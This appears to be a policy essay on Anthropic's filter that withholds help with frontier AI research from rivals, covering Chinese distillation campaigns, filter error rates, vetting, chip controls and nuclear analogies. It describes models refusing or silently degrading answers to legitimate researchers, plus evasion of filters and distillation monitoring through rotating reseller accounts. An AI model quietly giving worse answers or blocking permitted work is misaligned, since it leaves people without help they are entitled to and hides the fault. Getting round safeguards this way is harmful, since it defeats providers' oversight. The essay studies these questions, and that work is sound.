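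Trailing companies can switch suppliers. Suppose the three best models on sale would make a trailing laboratory's research 1.92, 1.88 and 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. If only the leader refuses to sell to it, the laboratory uses the second-best model and its research slows by about 2%. If the second company also refuses, the total slowdown is 13%. Most of the effect therefore depends on the second company, which would have to turn away a new customer. Unless it shares the leader's worries about safety, it has a strong commercial incentive to sell.

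The large companies could agree to refuse help with AI research. According to Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already coordinate against unauthorized distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A joint refusal would be harder to defend because the dominant sellers would be agreeing not to supply their would-be competitors, and competition authorities would probably object.

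Even then, the trailing laboratory could download an open-weight model. In July, DW reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 rivaled Fable 5 on key benchmarks. Technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, the remaining difference wasn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. A company trying to build a frontier model may well be in the other 2%, but an open-weight model would still be a decent fallback.

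### Chinese laboratories

Anthropic refuses Chinese laboratories altogether, and they have strong reasons to get in anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of distilling Claude in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for training its own model |
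| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

The laboratories bought their access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release during its campaign. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) cites an estimate by the Oxford China Policy Lab that resellers in China offer Claude for as little as a tenth of the list price. If the ban were working well, one would expect Claude to cost more in China than elsewhere.

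Anthropic recognized these campaigns by their volume and repetition. A lab that wants research help rather than training data is much harder to spot. A hundred engineers who each asked Claude 20 questions a day would take 75 working days to reach DeepSeek's total, and most of their questions would look like ordinary programming. Monitoring for distillation would probably miss them, which is a reason to filter by topic as well.

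In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had already named three of them, and the agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and thought the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They wrote that the companies spread their activity over several providers "to avoid single-point detection" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). The agencies said Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year, months after Anthropic announced stronger defenses.

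China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and threatens "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese companies. This is a fair defense of distillation in general, but it does not address the fraudulent accounts.

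The two governments had already discussed the matter in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

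Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A provider is unlikely to notice someone collecting 5,000 answers. But distillation on that scale transfers only selected skills, not the stronger model's full ability. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

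Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic had not disclosed enough for people to fully believe its claims about distillation. He suspects that the companies could stop distillation only by making their models less useful to paying customers. Public evidence suggests that distillation is widespread, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of China's progress it explains.

### Whether the Fable 5 filter works

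Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought the new filters were much harder to get around than the ban on Chinese customers. He said Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own model development (Shen 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). He has a point, because a reseller that hides a customer's identity still can't hide the subject of the customer's question.

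However, Chan was speaking in the week of the release, before anyone could know how well the filter worked. Within days, researchers had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic had rated as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. That is a reason to doubt "nearly impossible", though it does not prove that the filter on AI development is equally weak.

Kimi K3's high scores in July are weak evidence on this question, because Moonshot had probably done most of the work before Fable 5 came out. The fallback is a bigger problem for Chan's view, because even with a perfect filter, a Chinese laboratory with resold access to Claude would still get an Opus model's help with a pretraining pipeline. The filter probably makes Anthropic's best model less useful to Chinese developers, but it does not cut them off from Claude.

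### What people use instead

The June restriction also gave other developers a reason to build alternatives. Lambert wrote that it had united his fellow open-model developers in wanting AI they could trust, modify and control. American companies were already building open models before Anthropic introduced its filter. Nvidia had released its flagship open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, a week earlier.

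For now, Americans who want an open model often choose a Chinese one. The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia, the search company Perplexity and Stanford University were using Alibaba's Qwen models in some of their work. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. It adds that Western laboratories also train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones, which supports the commerce ministry's point that distillation happens in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also found that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models.

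In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this trend a security risk, The Record reported. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and build up American open models. The companies they examined, including Airbnb and DoorDash, had chosen Chinese models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customize.

None of those reasons is related to denial, and most of Qwen's rise came before June, so a filter on AI research is at most a small additional cause. But the filter mainly affects people who build models, and they can switch to a Chinese model more easily than most customers. Those who switch will rely on models whose developers have published very little about safety.

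### Where safety research overlaps with model development

Safety researchers spend much of their time on the same kind of programming as the people who make models more capable. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, may need to run a large model across many chips and record its internal signals. Some also train small models from scratch to watch a behavior emerge. The code for both tasks resembles the code that frontier companies write.

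A safety team that rewards a model for honest answers can use the same reinforcement learning software as a team that rewards it for working programs, and both need the same help if a training run becomes unstable. Evaluation overlaps too, because a set of hard, automatically scored tasks can test a model for a dangerous ability or train the model to acquire it.

A request for help with any of this may contain no sign of its purpose. The researcher could explain that the work is for safety, but a competitor could say the same.

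Outside safety researchers usually lose little from a fallback. Many study open-weight models, because they need access to the models' internals, and use Claude only to write code. Under the earlier assumptions, they would lose about 5% of their speed if the filter covered a third of the work that AI speeds up. Researchers who want to measure Fable 5 itself lose more, because they cannot test its full ability at frontier AI research.

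Researchers reacted more strongly in June than one would expect from these numbers. In a post that Goldman quotes, Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access, in an underhand way, to the best models for his work. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently on chips. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

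Some safety researchers said they hesitated to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the hidden filter. After Anthropic made the filter visible, one user reported being switched to a weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper, but found that model's work good. These people describe lost confidence more than abandoned projects, and most were reacting to the first two days, when Anthropic was still hiding the filter. Nobody seems to have measured how much safety research the visible filter has prevented.

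### Missed cases and false alarms

A filter can miss a request it should block or block one it should allow, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Wrongful blocks are especially hard to avoid here because so few requests concern frontier development.

Suppose that 100 out of a million requests would help someone build a competing frontier model. With invented error rates, three settings of the filter might give these results:

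| Setting | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Broad | 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 99% |

The medium filter produces eleven false alarms for every correct flag, even though it catches 90% of what it should and wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand. Anthropic's launch estimate of 0.03% of traffic would mean 300 flags per million requests, which is between the narrow and medium settings.

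False alarms also mostly affect people whose work resembles a competitor's. If professors and safety researchers who train models send 5,000 of the million requests and get all 1,000 false alarms, the medium filter wrongly blocks a fifth of their requests, even though its error rate across all harmless requests is still 0.1%.

How broad a filter should be depends on how much harm a missed case does. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because a single misuse could be catastrophic. A missed question about a training pipeline gives a competitor a few hours' help at most, and a rival would need answers to a great many of them to speed up noticeably. The case for a broad filter is therefore much weaker for AI development than for biology.

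A developer can reduce false alarms without missing more true cases by improving the classifier. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in more detail, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, Fable 5 then fell back about 85% less often on biology. If Anthropic could cut the 1,000 false alarms in the example by the same proportion, 150 would remain, still more than the 90 correct flags.

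Anthropic says it would have had to delay Claude Fable 5's general release by weeks or months if it had not launched with broad biology filters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

### Errors that nobody can report

Users could complain about the biology filter because they knew when it had stopped them. By the time Understanding AI published its article about "What is protein?", Fable 5 was answering the question normally. With a hidden filter, the user would have got a slightly worse answer and had nothing to report. The developer would have heard few complaints and might have concluded that the filter was accurate.

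A hidden restriction can also corrupt research. Suppose a safety researcher tests a new training method with code that Fable 5 wrote slightly worse than it could have. If the experiment fails because of the code, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work, and other people may drop the idea too. A visible fallback might slow the experiment down, but the researcher would know that another model had written the code.

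The US agencies nevertheless recommended a hidden measure against distillation in September, advising companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect a malicious distiller, MeriTalk reports. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

The agencies wanted companies to tell legitimate researchers about the changes. To do that, a company must know who the legitimate researchers are, and if it knows, it has little need to degrade their answers.

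### Vetted access and who does the vetting

Vetted access avoids some of these problems because the developer can judge the user as well as the request. Anthropic already vets biologists and security teams through the verification programs described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for life scientists.

A program for AI research could borrow features from these programs. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription plan for academic laboratories under which the company verifies the principal investigator, who can then add the laboratory's researchers. With a similar plan for AI research, Anthropic wouldn't have to investigate every doctoral student. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before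 giving it less restricted access. A program for AI research could check whether a laboratory protects its accounts and code from theft.

Anthropic could also ask how many chips the applicant has. A university group with too few chips to train a frontier model could get Fable 5's full help with little harm to safety or to Anthropic's competitive position. Commentator thezvi considers safety and competition both legitimate reasons for Anthropic to keep others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, but neither requires Anthropic to refuse this group. Applicants could get around a limit on chips, since a laboratory can rent more later or pass what it learns to a larger partner. But the number of chips is much easier to check than an applicant's intentions.

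Vetting favors established institutions. OpenAI limits its program to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and Anthropic's academic plan requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. An independent safety researcher might qualify for neither. A new program also takes time to start, and biologists were still waiting for access to Fable 5's full abilities two months after its release.

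The developer has a conflict of interest in vetting AI researchers that it mostly doesn't have in vetting biologists. Anthropic does not compete with a university's virology laboratory, but it may compete with an applicant who trains language models, or be the subject of the applicant's research. A researcher who needs Anthropic's approval every year has a reason to be less critical of its models.

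Vetting gives a company considerable influence even when it doesn't compete directly with the applicants. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic eventually extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

A government could do the vetting instead. It has less commercial interest in the outcome, but it might exclude foreign researchers or critics of its policies, and its reviews could be slow. Research funders or a group of universities might be better at judging whether a project is genuine, because they already review applications from the same researchers. But they know less about what a frontier company could learn from the work, so the developer would probably need a say on security.

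Applicants would need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal to someone outside the company, whoever does the vetting. Anthropic could set up such a program for small laboratories without dropping its filter for everyone else. It would give up the right to turn away a qualified researcher whose findings it expects to dislike.

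## What chip controls and nuclear nonproliferation show

Anthropic's filter on AI research is only six months old, so it offers little evidence of the long-run effects of such refusals. Governments have withheld two other technologies for longer. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and nuclear exporters have limited trade in the means of making bombs since the 1970s.

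### What makes chips controllable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control AI chips more easily than a model's other ingredients, such as data and algorithms.

Large collections of chips are detectable. A computer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs a building that satellites can photograph. Chips are also excludable, because whoever has one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up how fast they run. Their supply is concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

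The paper rates a trained model much lower on two of these properties and somewhat lower on a third. But those ratings are for the model itself, a file that a thief or a publisher can copy. A developer that sells access keeps the file on its own computers and sends out only answers, which makes access easier to control than the file:

| Property | AI chips | Trained model | Access sold by the developer |
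|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | The developer sees each request, but often not who sent it or why |
| Excludable | High | Medium | The developer can refuse anyone it can identify |
| Quantifiable | High | Low | Tokens are easy to count, but help with research is not |
| Concentrated supply | High | High | Few companies sell the best models, but several sell close substitutes |

Restrictions on AI help harm academics in large part because that help is harder to quantify than computing power. A government can write a chip rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power, which exempts nearly every university. A developer cannot set a similar threshold in tokens, because a short answer about a failing training run may help a competitor more than a million tokens of routine code. Anthropic therefore filters by topic, which affects professors as well as competitors.

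Models are also easier to replace than chips. ASML's chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that cannot buy the chips made with them has no quick way to replace those chips. But a laboratory that Anthropic refuses to serve can open an account with another developer the same day.

Even for chips, Sastry and colleagues expect control to weaken. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given ability, so a capability that only a few companies can afford today will spread. They suggest that chip controls may delay others from getting a capability but not prevent it. The value of a delay depends on the purpose of the controls. In a race, a year's delay is valuable because the leader will have moved on by then. If the aim is to keep someone from designing a pathogen, a year's delay helps only if people use it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation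 is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls such periods "adaptation buffers" and bases her alternative on them.

### What the chip controls have done

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has tightened the controls unevenly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not import the chips were renting them in other countries.

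A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in another country under a US arms embargo.

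The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so a Chinese company could rent roughly 760 of them at one data center before the rule applied. That is under 4% of the chips in the 20,000-chip computer described above. The rule should therefore affect anyone training a frontier model but not small customers.

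Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between sites, because data centers that share work over a network count as one. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

The Chinese developer Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

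A longer gap between releases matters even if each new model is as good as before, because a laboratory falls further behind until its next release. Suppose a laboratory's models are two months behind the best closed models at release. With a release every six months, it is five months behind on average and eight at worst. With a release every twelve months, it is eight months behind on average and fourteen at worst. Smaller updates would reduce these numbers, but a chip shortage would probably also make each new model worse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

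These are forecasts from the first days of the rule, and Moonshot's comes from unnamed sources. But Chinese demand for overseas chips already appears to be falling. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% in under four weeks.

The record of the previous four years is less impressive. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models in early December 2026, before the new rule could have had much effect. Leaky controls did not keep Chinese laboratories far from the frontier, but tight ones might still work, since the laboratories had other ways to get computing power. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), point to reports that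 smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale. The New York Times reported that an intermediary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

Chinese laboratories have also found ways to manage with fewer chips. Z.AI's newest model, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. Distillation also saves chips, and Reuters, which investigated the practice, warned that it could undercut the chip controls. Denying chips and denying models therefore depend on each other, because a laboratory short of chips can make up some of the difference with a better model, and refusing it that model makes the shortage worse.

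Z.AI is one of the few reported cases in which refusing access to models seems to have delayed a rival. It had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source said that American developers' increasingly effective defenses against distillation had helped delay it. The new chip rule could delay it further, into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as facing restrictions on both chips and model access at once, which will make it difficult to tell which is responsible if they fall behind.

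China's own chips have not yet made up for the ones the controls block. Ahmed lists the country's still-maturing chip technology among its laboratories' problems. But the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to improve that technology, and Beijing has strengthened it by discouraging laboratories from buying some Nvidia chips that it could have allowed. If the effort succeeds, the United States will have gained some years but lost a means of control. A developer that refuses access to its model faces the same trade-off sooner, because building a substitute for a model takes months.

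The November rule also formally abolished the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Although the government briefly cut off access to Fable 5 in June, its standing rules mostly cover hardware. For now, AI companies make most decisions about who can use their models.

### The nuclear bargain

In 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Countries negotiated the original treaty in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Under the 1968 agreement, countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the other members agreed not to acquire the weapons. In return, the countries without weapons would get help with civilian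 nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" toward disarmament.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are not diverting civilian material to weapons. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, explains in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that their powers have always been limited. Under a basic agreement, a country declares which sites the inspectors may visit. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, and that Iraq had a hidden weapons program. It then wrote stricter rules, which apply only in the 140 countries that have accepted them.

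In 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. In response, the main exporting countries added another barrier by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members follow voluntary guidelines on sensitive exports, and they drew up a list of items that they would sell only for use under the agency's inspections.

### Whether withholding technology stopped the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. After India's nuclear test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the motive. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

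Robichaud thinks nuclear weapons did not spread further mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building them. Export controls influenced that decision by making a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build. American or Soviet protection reduced allies' need for a bomb, and allies had to give up their own nuclear ambitions to keep that protection. The threat of sanctions and military force also discouraged governments, as did a growing belief that respectable countries do not build nuclear weapons.

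Research on nuclear trade suggests that supply affects the spread of nuclear weapons. Robichaud cites two political scientists. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Matthew Kroenig found that countries that received help with the most sensitive steps, such as enriching uranium, were more likely to get the bomb. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann found that even civilian assistance raised the risk. Part of that link may exist because countries that wanted a bomb had more reason to seek help.

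Other research is less favorable to denial. R. Scott Kemp of MIT, whose 2014 work Sastry and colleagues cite, studied the history of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He concluded that even developing countries could often build them without foreign help, and that governments should therefore pay more attention to what countries want than to what they can buy. Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the controls. Denial seems to have delayed programs and given other pressures time to work, but seldom to have stopped a determined government.

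West Germany's case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hold back a rival AI laboratory by refusal alone. A security guarantee took away much of the country's reason to want a bomb, but nothing Anthropic does changes the fact that a competitor needs a better model to stay in business.

A leading country can also badly misjudge its lead, as the US did in the early nuclear years. In a 1949 report, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report.

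The countries with nuclear weapons mostly kept them. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 warheads, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament has no deadline. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". India has refused for decades to join the treaty, which it considers discriminatory. But nearly every other country joined and stayed in, so an unequal bargain can last if the weaker parties get enough out of it.

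### Where the comparison with AI research fails

Uranium and chips both go through long, expensive processing in a small number of places. Sastry and colleagues note that some steps in chipmaking have a single supplier, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' list has at least six. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent of an open-weight model. A country with a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium, while someone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of an enormous training run without needing the chips that produced it.

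Nuclear programs divide fairly clearly into civilian and military ones, which gives inspectors a distinction to check. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that AI has no such division. Neither does AI research, since a laboratory uses much the same code to train harmless and dangerous models.

Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A refusal that holds a rival back by two months can therefore be worth something in an AI race, although two months would have meant little to a country that was going to have the bomb for decades. But because the value rises gradually, there is no obvious point at which the leader should start or stop refusing.

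Governments decide on nuclear and chip export controls, but an AI company decides for itself whether to refuse rivals the use of its model for AI research. Export controls lose sales for the companies they cover, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to argue against a chip control that goes too far. Anthropic loses few sales by its own filter and gains if its competitors slow down, so none of the people deciding on the filter has a commercial reason to object to it. Governments are not neutral either, since the United States wants to stay ahead of China, but they at least answer to voters and courts for more than one company's profits.

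Anthropic also offers little in return. It lets most of the customers it refuses use Fable 5 for everything except frontier AI development, which is a little like the treaty's help with civilian technology. But it has promised them nothing closer to disarmament than a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for its own research. A laboratory that Anthropic's filter stops also has no conditions it can meet to earn better treatment. By contrast, a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security sets conditions for a chip export license. The buyer has to screen its customers, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment, and the applicant has to list remote users from China and seven other places. Those conditions are burdensome, but a company can meet them.

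Finally, Anthropic says it is refusing to help laboratories with weaker safeguards, but no outside body checks which laboratories have them, or whether Anthropic uses the time it gains to work on safety. The nonproliferation treaty is a poor model for supervising a leader, because its inspectors mostly visit countries without nuclear weapons and the nuclear states open their sites only voluntarily. It does let countries that gave up the bomb check that their neighbors have done the same, which makes their own restraint easier to maintain.

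Defenders of the filter can reply that nuclear controls were also weak at first. The treaty had few members and little means of enforcement in its early years, and states strengthened it only after the Indian test and the discovery of Iraq's program. Robichaud takes this as a reason not to despair of weak early rules on AI. But the nuclear states began with a bargain and added enforcement later. Anthropic has begun enforcing without yet proposing a bargain to the laboratories it refuses.

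### *Superintelligence Strategy*

The main attempt to adapt nuclear strategy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who is now the head of AI at Meta. They recommend different policies for different opponents.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips as they do enriched uranium, and developers would protect their models from theft and misuse. This reasoning supports Anthropic's filters on biology and cybersecurity better than its filter on AI research, since a terrorist group will not train a frontier model.

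*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends deterrence between rival powers, arguing that one country could not plausibly keep a decisive AI project secret from another superpower. It also rejects having a single project try to monopolize the technology. A country close to dominance through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage its project first, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If this argument is right, refusing Chinese laboratories access would become dangerous once it produced a decisive lead, because that lead would provoke an attack.

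In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without any human involvement. This limit would apply above all to the leader. MAIM is therefore closer to proposals to restrict everyone's automated research than to a filter that leaves the leader's own research unrestricted.

Critics have challenged nearly every part of the plan. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. That is possible, but the evidence is almost evenly balanced on whether software progress would keep accelerating.

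Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer a country away from the riskiest methods, and would force it to spend heavily on protection. Their reply is reasonable, but those effects fall short of deterring a country from trying. *Against racing to AGI* is more favorable to deterrence, but it too expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. It also warns of escalation, because if countries learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, they could threaten each other only with missiles.

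Most of the other criticism concerns how well rivals can monitor each other. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that observing a rival's progress would be harder than the plan assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. David Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion would take months or years in most projections, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe the attack would have to be.

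The automation of AI research is harder to see than a power grid failure because it happens bit by bit inside a few companies, and harder still when a developer keeps its best model internal. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment from outside before deciding whether to attack.

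## How leading developers have behaved and who can check them

Denial makes AI safer only if the leader uses its longer lead for safety work, and it is most dangerous if the leader doesn't and nobody can stop it. The Fable 5 filter is too recent to show whether either condition holds. But the leading companies had to choose between caution and speed several times in 2026, and some institutions have at least limited power over those choices.

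### Models held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not make the model generally available. It gave access to selected organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. The public got access to a model of this class nine weeks later, with the release of Fable 5.

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of sales while OpenAI was close behind, which is good evidence that it will accept some commercial loss to prevent misuse. The delay is only weak evidence that Anthropic would slow its own research, because its staff could use Mythos Preview in the meantime. For those nine weeks, the delay also denied the model to any rival laboratory that had not been given access.

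Model 2, the stronger internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, raises the same problem. Axios reports that staff use it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, so the decision not to release Model 2 may have little to do with either caution or a wish to hoard the model. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 could be specialized for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers.

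Anthropic tests whether its models can find the root cause of research problems that its staff have already solved. The company thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic's staff therefore have a better research tool than any customer, including the vetted partners who get Mythos 5.

Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely, and first tried it in parts of the company with better controls. But the review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and the model has not had the full testing that precedes a public release. Using a model internally before fully testing it makes sense if the main worry is what customers might do with it, but less sense if the main danger is automated research, which happens inside the company.

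### The promise to halt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included something close to a promise to stop. It refers to a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in its 24 February 2026 rewrite of the policy. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

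Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Williams and Freund largely accept this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In part, the rewrite made an existing weakness easier to see. But many people believed the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

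The rewrite came six weeks before Mythos Preview. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had begun pushing for the change a year earlier, so the timing does not show that the new model prompted it. Still, the episode shows that a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise to stop before having to keep it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors:

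| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold, and no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs about the same | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
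| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

In the first row, Anthropic promises to spend a lead on safety, as the safety argument requires. Denial would make that promise more likely to apply. Suppose Anthropic no longer counted a competitor as close once it was six months behind. The promise would not apply while Anthropic's lead was four months. If denial added 1.6 months a year, as in the earlier estimate, the promise would take effect after 15 months. Anthropic would then have to use any further lead for safety until it could make its argument.

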